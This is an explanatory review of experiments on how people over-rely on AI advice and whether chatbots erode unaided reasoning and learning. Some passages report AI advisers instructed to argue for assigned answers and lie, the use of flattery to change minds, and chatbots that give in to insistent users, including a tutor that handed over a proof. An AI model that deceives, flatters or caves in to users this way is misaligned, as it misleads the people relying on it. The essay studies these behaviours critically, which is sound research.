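People with access to a chatbot opened the chat on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right, which is 25 points more, and 31.5% when it was wrong, which is 14 points less (15 in the paper's abstract). Those with the chatbot were also more confident, at 77% on average compared with 65% for those working alone, and people who had received more wrong answers were not detectably less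 confident.

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Their unaided accuracy fell from 47% to 33%, but they were no more likely to open the chat or follow its wrong answers. People who used the chatbot regularly still solved 71% of the puzzles when it was right, but only 12% when it was wrong.

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each right answer, entered them in a lottery, and told them immediately whether each answer was right. These participants rejected 42% of the wrong AI answers they looked up, compared with 20% in the control group, but still followed more than half.

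Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its wrong answers. People who enjoyed effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, and people who scored higher on a two-minute intelligence test were less likely to accept them. Neither trait predicted resistance in the data from the second experiment alone.

Shaw and Nave call the main pattern "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, a term that would usually include surrender but that they reserve for delegating part of a task and still judging the result. When people consulted the AI and it was wrong, they followed its answer in 73% of cases, which the researchers counted as surrender, and corrected it in 20%, which counted as offloading. In the other 7%, people rejected the AI's answer but still got the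 puzzle wrong.

The distinction is about how people think, but the count is based only on their final answers. It may therefore include people who read the AI's explanation carefully and mistakenly found it convincing. It also leaves out people who surrendered by copying a right answer without reading the explanation.

### What counts as reliance

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes three common measures of reliance. Agreement is how often a person's final answer matches the AI's. Switch fraction is how often people abandon their own first answer for the AI's. Weight of advice applies to numerical estimates and measures how far a person moves towards the AI's estimate. If someone guesses 100, receives the advice 200 and settles on 150, they have moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5.

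The rate at which people agree with a chatbot's wrong answers overstates how much they rely on it, because some would have given the same answers anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts over-reliance only when a person starts with the right answer, gets wrong advice and switches to it. Shaw and Nave did not collect first answers, so their 80% figure measures only agreement. Their chatbot's wrong answers were also the ones people tend to come up with on their own.

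Their other figures allow a rough estimate of how often a wrong chatbot answer replaced a right one. Wrong chatbot answers lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points across all the puzzles, but people consulted the chatbot on only 53% of them. If the wrong answers had no effect on the other puzzles, they lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the puzzles where people consulted it. So for every 100 wrong answers people looked up, they accepted 80, but only about 27 of those replaced a right answer.

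The chatbot's right answers more than made up for this. In the first experiment, people with access to a chatbot that was wrong half the time solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for people working alone. Participants who received pay and feedback did no better overall with the chatbot (about 63%) than without it (about 64%).

All these measures work best when a question has a single answer. A chatbot may give a sound argument for a bad recommendation, and a user may accept the argument but ignore the recommendation. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking how users' choices change over a whole conversation and whether users achieve what they set out to do.

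### Telling right advice from wrong

A high acceptance rate can mean that people are too trusting or that they can't tell good advice from bad. Signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates the two. It needs two rates: the share of right advice that a person accepts (H, for hits) and the share of wrong advice that they accept (F, for false alarms). The standard formulas, as given in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), are

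d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The first measure, d′, is discrimination, which is zero for someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often. The second, c, is bias, which is negative for people inclined to accept advice and positive for people inclined to reject it.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. It looked at cases where the AI contradicted a person's first choice. The table uses the formulas above to compare these cases with Shaw and Nave's results.

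| Study | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 93% | 80% | 0.6 | −1.1 |
| Shaw and Nave, third experiment, control group | 88% | 80% | 0.3 | −1.0 |
| Shaw and Nave, third experiment, pay and feedback | 92% | 58% | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| Berger and colleagues | 34% | 20% | 0.4 | +0.6 |

Pay and feedback mainly helped people tell the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. People accepted far fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones, so they had not simply become suspicious of the chatbot.

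In Berger's datasets, people were about as poor at telling right advice from wrong as Shaw and Nave's unpaid participants, but they erred in the opposite direction, sticking to their own judgement even though the AI was right 77% of the time. The rates are not strictly comparable, because Shaw and Nave's cover only people who chose to consult the chatbot, including those who already agreed with it. Most of the systems in Berger's datasets also gave a verdict or a probability, whereas a chatbot gives an argument. Still, the results show that people do not always accept what a machine tells them.

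### Fewer people say "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments in which 3,132 participants could decline to answer questions. The researchers asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people rarely write about online, so the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always answered incorrectly.

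In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. Displaying the AI's answer automatically, as search engines now often do, had much the same effect.

People with access to the AI also gave fewer right answers. When no money was at stake, they got 9% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Some must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out, which is over-reliance in the strict sense. People with the AI had an average confidence of 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people without it.

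In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and received nothing for declining to answer. With the AI available, these incentives raised accuracy by five to seven points. People still declined only 2–8% of questions, compared with 21–41% with the same incentives but no AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond. A simpler explanation is that people thought the AI's answers were right. Under this payment rule, answering is better than declining whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, and people with the AI rated their confidence at about 74 out of 100. Answering made sense given that confidence, and their mistake was trusting the AI too much. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the two explanations.

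The design shows how people respond to bad advice, but not how often they receive it. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed the hardest of the six questions but often got the others right. If people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right, much of the change would be an improvement, but nobody has tested this.

### Advisers who are always wrong

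*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested in four experiments whether people learn to discount a bad assistant as they use it. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. The adviser was usually an OpenAI model instructed to argue for a particular answer, lying if necessary. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

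The table shows how often the adviser changed people's answers in the fifth conversation. Those who received feedback learned the correct answer after each conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: people unsure of their answer | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: people unsure of their answer | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
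| 3: people sure of a right answer | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: people sure of a right answer | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had always been right (the difference between 38% and 48% could be chance). The third experiment is the most troubling. People began it 95% confident in a correct answer, but nearly half of those without feedback switched to a false one on the advice of an assistant that had been wrong every time.

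The high figures in the first two experiments are less surprising because Jones and colleagues chose the final question from those each person had been least confident about, and estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

People without feedback noticed some of the falsehoods. In the early conversations of the third experiment, the AI persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth, and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. But people who had resisted a false claim were no more sceptical of the AI later. Perhaps they were sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

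The results also help explain why pay and feedback worked in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, which tested them only in combination. Marcoccia's participants improved a little when they had money at stake but got no feedback. Jones's participants became much better at judging the adviser with feedback alone. Feedback therefore probably accounted for most of the effect in Shaw and Nave's experiment, though the tasks differed too much for a firm conclusion. Users seldom get prompt feedback on advice about careers or relationships, and may never get it on questions of history or politics.

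In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with other participants as advisers. The AI was 35 percentage points more persuasive with a perfect record than with a mixed one. For human advisers, the difference was only 6 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants trusted the AI from the start. In the first conversation, it changed the minds of 83% of those who disagreed with it, compared with 50% for human advisers. The 35-point gap came more from the mixed record reducing trust in the AI than from the perfect record increasing it.

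This is probably because the human advisers explained themselves badly. The researchers assigned them answers to argue for, often on subjects they knew little about. Even when arguing for the right answer, they said something false in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. A participant who learned that such an adviser had been right might reasonably think it was luck. The experiment supports the claim that people trust chatbots more than ordinary sources only when the ordinary source is a poorly informed stranger, because it did not include teachers or encyclopaedias.

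As in Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to mislead. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject got more of its questions right at the start but were no better at resisting the adviser's wrong answers.

### When it is rational to accept almost everything

Heavy reliance on an AI can be rational, and this is the strongest objection to reading these results as a failure of critical thinking. Shaw and Nave themselves say that cognitive surrender is not inherently irrational, since deferring to a more accurate system may be the best policy.

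Suppose an AI is right on 80 questions out of 100. A user accepts 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, much as Shaw and Nave's participants did. They accept 72 right answers and 16 wrong ones, and reject the other 12. If they then work out those 12 themselves and get half of them right, they score 72 + 6 = 78, compared with 80 if they had accepted every answer.

The user rejects wrong answers twice as often as right ones, but still gets fewer right than if they had accepted every answer. Because the AI is usually right, 8 of the 12 rejected answers were correct, and the user's replacements each had only a 50% chance of being right. (To get 6 of the 12 right, the user must sometimes settle on the AI's answer after all. If they always gave a different answer, their score could not exceed 76.) If the user still accepted 90% of right answers, they would have to accept fewer than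 60% of wrong ones for their scepticism to improve their score.

Berger and colleagues also conclude, more generally, that the more accurate the AI is compared with the person, the more the person gains by tending to accept its advice. In one of their datasets, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. They were right 51% of the time on their own and the AI was right 87% of the time, so they would have done better by taking more of its advice.

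The objection is correct about individual answers. A high rate of accepted errors does not show that someone is reasoning badly, and advice to be more sceptical could make people less accurate. But in the example, all mistakes are equally serious and equally likely on every question. It also leaves out other users, and any loss of practice that would matter once the assistant was gone.

Checking the AI's answer or declining to answer becomes more valuable as mistakes become more expensive. High costs do not by themselves favour a person's own answer over the AI's, because if every mistake costs the same, the best policy is still the one that produces the fewest. With an AI that is wrong a fifth of the time, a check that catches every error is worth up to a fifth of the cost of an error, or £2 when a mistake costs £10 and £2,000 when it costs £10,000. If no check is possible and a wrong answer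 costs more than four times what a right one gains, declining is better. Marcoccia's results are therefore worrying, since people with AI advice almost stopped declining to answer.

An AI's errors may also cluster on unfamiliar questions. For example, it might be right on 95% of familiar questions but only 35% of unfamiliar ones. If three-quarters of the questions are familiar, it is right 80% of the time overall. A user who is right half the time on any question would score 80% by accepting every answer, and nearly 84% by accepting only the answers to familiar questions and answering the rest themselves. To do that, they must know where the AI is weak. Jones's participants could not identify an adviser that was wrong every time unless someone told them the correct answers.

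When many people rely on the same AI, they make the same mistakes. Suppose eleven people each have a 65% chance of answering a question correctly, independently of one another. A majority of them will be right about 85% of the time. If all eleven instead accept the answer of an AI that is right 80% of the time, each person becomes more accurate, but the majority's accuracy falls to 80%. The loss is greater in a larger group, since a majority of 101 independent people would be right more than 99% of the time.

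This loss is smaller with real people because their mistakes are not fully independent. In Berger's datasets, when the AI had wrongly contradicted one person, a second person who had not seen its answer still agreed with it about half the time. But shared errors can also cause harm outside of voting. In their paper on over-reliance, Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of trading systems that all misread the same news and cause a sudden market crash.

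### Is the training to blame?

None of these experiments varied how the assistant was trained. Shaw and Nave controlled GPT-4o's accuracy with hidden instructions, Marcoccia and colleagues mostly showed recorded answers from one model, and Jones and colleagues told their models what to argue. The results fit the offloading explanation as well as one based on human ratings, because any quick and plausible source might have had the same effect.

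In Jones's third experiment, some participants had no conversation and saw only a message stating which answer was correct. This changed 17% of answers in the final round, compared with 42% for conversations. The difference suggests that conversations made people more willing to accept the answer than the message alone did, but the arguments could explain this as easily as the pleasing manner that ratings encourage.

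Flattery was the tactic most consistently associated with changing participants' answers. When the AI flattered a participant in its first message, the odds that it would change their answer were about two and a half times as high, after accounting for how the participant had opened the conversation. But the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. GPT-5 also changed most people's minds while using flattery in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for the older GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

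Wen and colleagues compared how often people accepted a model's wrong answers before and after preference training. They found a large increase, but its size is uncertain because of flaws in how they trained their reading model.

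## Do people reason worse after the assistant is taken away?

To find out whether using a chatbot weakens people's reasoning, researchers have to test them without it afterwards. Most such experiments find that people who practised with an assistant that gives answers do somewhat worse on the later test than people who practised without one. A few find no clear difference, and one finds an improvement.

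Doing worse can mean failing to learn a skill, losing a skill one already had, or giving up sooner on problems one could have solved. A student who copies the answers to a week's homework has failed to learn that week's material but is no worse at mathematics than before, whereas a doctor who used to spot tumours and now misses them has lost a skill.

The evidence that people fail to learn is fairly good. It comes from randomised experiments in several subjects, though most tested people within about an hour and the longest follow-up was 45 days. The evidence that people give up sooner covers only the few minutes after the assistant is taken away. The evidence that people lose skills is the weakest, because it comes from one study of doctors over a few months and one of news readers over four weeks, and neither had a control group that never used AI.

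### Fifteen minutes with GPT-5

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a side panel for the first 12. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so participants could type "answer?" and receive it. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning for the last three problems. The control group did all 15 without help. Participants in both groups could skip problems and saw the correct solution after entering a wrong answer. Their pay did not depend on their results.

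The table shows how people did on the three test problems that ended each experiment.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3: reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row exaggerates the effect. To limit the study to people who could handle basic fractions, Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. But people with the assistant could reach three by copying its answers. The researchers dropped 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, which removed far more of the weakest people from the control group. This bias could explain the entire 17-point gap. If the 43 people dropped from the control group would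 have solved about one test problem in ten, putting them back would erase it.

Liu and colleagues designed the second experiment to avoid this problem. Its 667 participants first attempted three easy problems without help, and the researchers dropped those who solved none. Together with an attention check, this removed about 12% of one group and 13% of the other. The control group also had a panel of worked examples during practice, which disappeared before the test, so both groups lost something from their screens. The gap fell to 6 points, or 7 among people who had solved all three easy problems.

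Six points is therefore a better estimate than 17, and some of that difference may come from remembering a practice problem. In both fraction experiments, one of the three test problems was the same as a practice problem. People in the control group had either solved it themselves or seen the solution after getting it wrong, while many in the AI group had probably copied the answer.

The control group may have done better because its members were warmed up. They had just done 11 or 12 fraction problems by hand, and much of the AI group had not. The gap may therefore not mean that the AI group lost a skill, even though most adults learned fractions at school. People who mostly asked the assistant for answers scored 11 points lower on the test than on the pretest, but the test problems were harder. The control group's score may have stayed level only because its members had practised.

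The reading experiment is closer to critical thinking. Participants read two short texts that took different positions on an issue, such as whether video-game contests are sports, and chose how one writer would respond to the other. They answered one pretest question, five practice questions and three test questions. The AI group scored 13 points lower on the test. The analysis included only 168 people, so the true effect could be anywhere from slight to substantial.

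### Asking for answers and asking for hints

After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used the assistant.

| Group | People | Test problems solved | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly asked for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Did not use the assistant | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% |

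The researchers caution that this comparison does not establish that asking for answers is harmful or that asking for hints is safe, because people chose for themselves how to use the assistant. Those who asked for hints may have been more interested in fractions or more willing to make an effort, and so might have done better on the test anyway.

The third row shows that this matters. People who ignored the assistant solved the problems themselves, as the control group did, yet they scored 12 points higher. The assistant can hardly have caused that difference. They were probably more able or more motivated, even though the groups had not differed significantly on the pretest. The pretest was a crude measure of ability because it had only three easy problems. If it failed to detect a difference that large, it could also have failed to detect one between the people who asked for answers and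 those who asked for hints.

### Giving up sooner

Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of lost persistence, since there was no penalty for a wrong answer and people could always guess. Skipped problems counted as unsolved, so part of the gap in test scores may come from people who didn't try. In each experiment, the difference in skipping was about half as large as the difference in problems solved, so skipping can explain at most about half of the gap. It probably explains less, because some people who skipped a problem would have got it wrong.

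The evidence on persistence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The first experiment has the same selection problem as it did for test scores, because the people dropped from the control group may well have been the most likely to skip. In the second and largest experiment, the difference of 3 points was not statistically significant, so it could be chance. The reading experiment found a significant difference, but it amounts to about 20 skipped questions in the AI group against two or three in the control group. The researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts in that time.

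Liu and colleagues suggest that people might give up sooner because getting answers in seconds makes a two-minute problem feel slow, and because people who never struggle through a problem don't discover that they can solve it. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments tested neither. A simpler possibility is that people were annoyed at losing the assistant. The control groups in the second and third experiments lost a panel of worked examples or reading tips, which is not much like losing an assistant that does the work. People on a flat fee who have just lost that assistant may skip the last few problems without having become less persistent in general. A test the next day on a different task would help to distinguish brief annoyance from a change in habits, but Liu and colleagues tested people only in the same session.

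### Learning something new with the answers to hand

People who are still learning a skill offer a clearer test, because they cannot lose a skill they never had. In the best-known experiment, run in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues divided nearly 1,000 pupils into three groups (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). All practised mathematics problems in class and later took a test without help. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment ran in about 50 classrooms, with four 90-minute sessions that covered some 15% of the term's mathematics.

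One group practised with textbooks and notes only. A second also had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same underlying model but, as Knowledge at Wharton describes it, included input from teachers and guided pupils with hints instead of giving them the answers. The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that GPT Base raised scores on the practice problems by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. Once the chatbots were gone, pupils who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had one. (These are relative changes, so if the control group had averaged 60 out of 100, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 50.)

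Bastani and colleagues say that pupils used GPT Base as a crutch and that the safeguards in GPT Tutor largely prevented the harm. They assigned the chatbots at random, so their results are much better evidence about answers and hints than the self-reports in Liu's experiment. But GPT Tutor also had the teachers' input, so hints may not be the only reason it did less harm.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar loss among working adults. They paid 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none had used before. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points (the paper gives the difference as 17%). The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks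 either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions.

The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin's screen recordings showed that the control group ran into more errors and had to fix them unaided, which is a likely explanation. Spotting errors is part of critical thinking, and a person needs that skill to supervise an AI that writes code.

Four of the programmers just had the assistant write the code and averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny and self-selected, so the difference is more useful for forming hypotheses than as evidence. The main comparison is randomised but still imprecise, with 26 people on each side.

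All research of this kind is vulnerable to participants using AI when told not to. In Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies on their first recruitment site, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. The researchers changed to another site and checked the screen recordings. Liu and colleagues also recruited online but relied on asking people not to use AI or search engines, though they required answers as fractions to discourage the use of calculators. If people who had just lost an assistant were more or less likely to cheat than people who had never had one, the test scores would be biased.

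The longest follow-up in a randomised experiment comes from Barcaui, who in 2025 gave 120 students a surprise test 45 days after they had studied a topic with or without ChatGPT. Students who had used the chatbot without restrictions scored 11 percentage points lower, according to Fan's 2026 review of this research, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*. This suggests that the loss can last beyond the day of the experiment. However, the test measured how much of the topic students had retained, and someone can remember less about a subject but still be able to judge an argument.

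### Experiments that found no loss

In one experiment, students learned more with ordinary ChatGPT. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 Middlebury College students up to 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing or carbon capture, and write an essay on it. All the students then took a test without AI. Those who could use AI for the essay scored 7.2 points higher than the other group, which averaged 56.3%. A week later, again without AI, the students who had been allowed to use it were still 3.9 points ahead, and graders rated their new essays 0.24 standard deviations better.

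This seems to contradict the Turkish result, but the students were doing something different. Pupils practising mathematics learn by working out the answers, and a chatbot that supplies them removes the exercise. Students reading about gene editing need explanations, which a chatbot can provide. In the most common use, students asked it to explain a concept. Both groups also spent about the same time on the task, and those with AI moved some of their effort from writing to reading and searching. The few who mainly had the chatbot write for them produced better essays in the first session but had lost that advantage a week later. (Here too, students chose how to use it.)

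Outside a laboratory, students can stop as soon as they have an answer. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. It compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require manipulating a graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. There was no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds, who have less access to chatbots. The difference disappeared in supervised placement tests.

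On supervised tests of what college students had retained, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If students would otherwise have got 60% of the word problems right, they got about 53%. The true fall in the odds could be anything from 2% to 44%. The researchers also didn't see who used a chatbot, so they inferred its effect from the difference between the two types of problem. But the pattern is hard to explain in other ways, because the odds of a correct answer went up on unsupervised tests, where students could still use AI.

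*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised comparison over weeks instead of minutes. The 153 students, in a course on mathematical proof at Carnegie Mellon University, got access to an AI system after either their first or second midterm exam. The system included a chatbot instructed to avoid complete answers and a tool that commented on proofs the students had already attempted. Students with early access scored 2.56 points higher on homework. On the second midterm, which they took without AI, they averaged 69.95, compared with 71.52 for students still waiting for access.

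After adjustment for the first exam, the early group scored 2.47 points lower, but this could be chance, since the plausible range runs from 5.6 points lower to 0.7 points higher. The result makes a large benefit from access unlikely, but does not show whether access did harm. The comparison may understate the effect of AI in general, because the course did not stop students in the waiting group from using other chatbots for homework.

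Once everyone had access, students scored about 3 points lower on the third exam for every 100 messages they sent to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues adjusted for earlier exam scores and confidence, but their recommendation against using a chatbot as a tutor goes further than their evidence allows. Students who are falling behind have more reason to ask for help, and earlier exam scores and a confidence questionnaire don't fully capture that. The only randomised comparison in the study tested the chatbot and the feedback tool together.

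*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports a more artificial experiment, in which 124 people solved puzzles by using five clues to put six objects in order. In the middle 20 minutes, some of them could press a button that revealed the correct position of one object, for a small penalty in points. People used the button more when the penalty was smaller, though the difference was only weakly significant. After the button was removed, all the groups placed about the same number of objects correctly, but the group that had the smaller penalty took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who never had a button.

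Wu and colleagues also report that people who pressed the button did worse later, and that those who thought longer before pressing it improved more. Neither comparison was randomised. The randomised groups differed in speed but not in accuracy, and everyone got better at the puzzles, so at most the button slowed people's learning.

Other researchers have found that AI improves people's work without detectably changing what they learn. Fan's review includes a 117-person experiment by a different Fan and colleagues (2025), in which ChatGPT improved essays but made no detectable difference to how much knowledge people gained or how well they applied it to new problems. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Bassner and colleagues (2026), in which students did a 90-minute programming exercise with ChatGPT, with an AI tutor that gave hints, or with no AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise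 but did not learn significantly more. These results make a universal decline unlikely, but the samples are so small that the experiments could easily have missed a loss as large as the one Liu and colleagues found in their second experiment.

Meta-analyses, which pool many studies, don't settle the question. Fan describes one by Deng and colleagues that found a large average benefit from ChatGPT, of 0.7 standard deviations, but that figure measures performance. Reviews that separate what people do with the chatbot from what they can do later find a short-term boost and uncertain lasting benefits. Strohmaier and colleagues estimated a smaller benefit in mathematics education, of 0.42 standard deviations, and there were signs that studies with unimpressive results had gone unpublished. In a third review, of 56 studies, only 21% had enough participants to meet a minimum standard for detecting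 an effect. Averages from these studies may therefore overstate or understate the effect on unaided reasoning.

### Losing a skill one already has

The most widely cited evidence that professionals lose skills concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied experienced doctors at four clinics in Poland that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths on the screen. The study included only examinations done without the AI, in the three months before the clinics introduced it and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

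These doctors had already mastered the skill, so the result can't be a failure to learn. A missed adenoma can also have serious consequences. But the study was observational and had no comparison with clinics that never introduced the AI. Liu and colleagues count it among the largely correlational evidence on lost skills. Critics pointed out that the clinics carried out far more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The patients may also have differed. Even when doctors used the AI in the second period, they found adenomas in about 25% of examinations, which is fewer than they had found without it in the first. Losing the habit of looking carefully would not by itself explain this drop, so something else had probably changed as well.

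*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing critical thinking. In three sessions over four weeks, participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. In each session, they first judged some items alone, then discussed the same items with a chatbot that searched the web and tried to persuade them of the truth, and finally judged new items without it. The chatbot improved their accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they were using it.

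On the new items at the end of each session, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the fourth week than at the start of the study. People still recognised real news as well as before but missed more of the fakes. Rani and colleagues say that AI may degrade people's ability to detect misinformation in the long term, but another of their measures gives less support for this. At the start of the last session, two weeks after people last talked to the chatbot, their accuracy was 6.8 points lower than at the start of the first session, which was not a statistically significant difference. If the skill itself had decayed, accuracy should have been clearly lower then too.

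The sharper fall at the end of each session may have come from tiredness, or from people being less careful after a machine had done the checking. The study had no group that judged the same kinds of items without ever using AI, so the researchers couldn't separate these explanations from boredom or harder items. They analysed only 67 of the 105 people they had recruited, since 28 dropped out and another 10 failed attention checks. The study shows more convincingly that repeated discussions with a persuasive and usually correct chatbot did not teach people to recognise fakes. Over the month, about a quarter of the participants nevertheless became more confident that the AI was teaching them something.

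### Would any source of easy answers do this?

Most of these results can be explained without training on human ratings. The AI in the Polish clinics only marked places on an image. It did not flatter the doctors, explain itself or adjust its answers to please them, so any skill they lost through using it would support the offloading explanation. The button in the puzzle experiment had no personality either. In Turkey, both chatbots ran on the same model and so had the same preference training, but only the one that gave answers freely did clear harm. This shows that such training is not enough to cause a loss when the chatbot does not give the answers.

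Ratings could still contribute by making assistants more likely to do people's thinking for them. Liu and colleagues describe current assistants as optimised for instant, complete responses. If raters prefer a full solution to a hint, preference training will make full solutions more common, and users will get less practice. The worst effects of easy answers would then come partly from training on ratings, but not from flattery or false claims.

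One conversation from the proof course shows how this could happen. A student asked for help with a problem, and the chatbot replied with guiding questions, as instructed. The student said they didn't know and wanted to be told, so it supplied a step. When the student demanded the answer, it gave them the main part of the proof. Other chatbots give in to users who insist on a wrong answer, and both behaviors may come from training that rewards pleasing users. But a model might also comply because its developers trained it to follow instructions. None of these experiments compared assistants trained in different ways, so they can't show how much of this compliance comes from ratings.

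## Can an assistant leave people reasoning better?

Conversations with a chatbot have corrected many people's false beliefs, and students who learned from an AI tutor have scored higher on tests they took without it. So using an assistant doesn't always leave people worse off. But most of this research measured what people believed or knew afterwards, which is weaker evidence of whether they had become better at judging claims for themselves.

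### Changing beliefs with facts

In the best-known experiments, from 2024, people described a conspiracy theory they believed and then discussed it with GPT-4, which argued against it. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. Many researchers had assumed that evidence could do little to change such beliefs, because people hold them for reasons other than accuracy. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to find out why their earlier experiments had worked. They ran two new experiments with 2,193 American adults, removing possible causes one at a time. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, starting at about 81 on average.

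| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| **Experiment 1 (GPT-4)** | |
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Experiment 2 (GPT-5.2)** | |
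| Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| A single message tailored to the participant | 11.8 |
| Conversation on an unrelated subject | 1.4 |

Only removing facts and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. In that version, the AI still said the theory was false but relied more on stories and appeals to empathy. Some of the other changes may have had small effects, since the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points.

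People changed their minds when a chatbot that disagreed with them gave them reasons. This counts against one form of the superstimulus argument, the claim that chatbots change minds mainly by being warm and agreeable. If that were so, the chatbot version without facts should have worked about as well as the others.

When a chatbot talks people out of a conspiracy theory, that is weak evidence that they have learned to reason better. In Hackenburg's political conversations, false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, so a chatbot that argued for a conspiracy theory might succeed in the same way. In Rani's study, a chatbot repeatedly steered participants towards correct judgements about news, but they got no better at spotting fakes on their own. Costello and colleagues, using data from 2024, found a larger effect among people who described themselves as willing to revise their beliefs,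 so the conversations seem to have drawn on an openness to evidence that people already had.

### Tutors tested without the AI

Tutoring is a fairer test, because a tutor's job is to leave people able to do something alone. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) gave 2,383 students a test modelled on the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school. The students then spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor or without a tutor, and took a second test with new questions. Those with an AI tutor improved by about 6 percentage points more than those without a tutor, or one and a half to two extra correct answers out of 27. They did about as well as those with human tutors.

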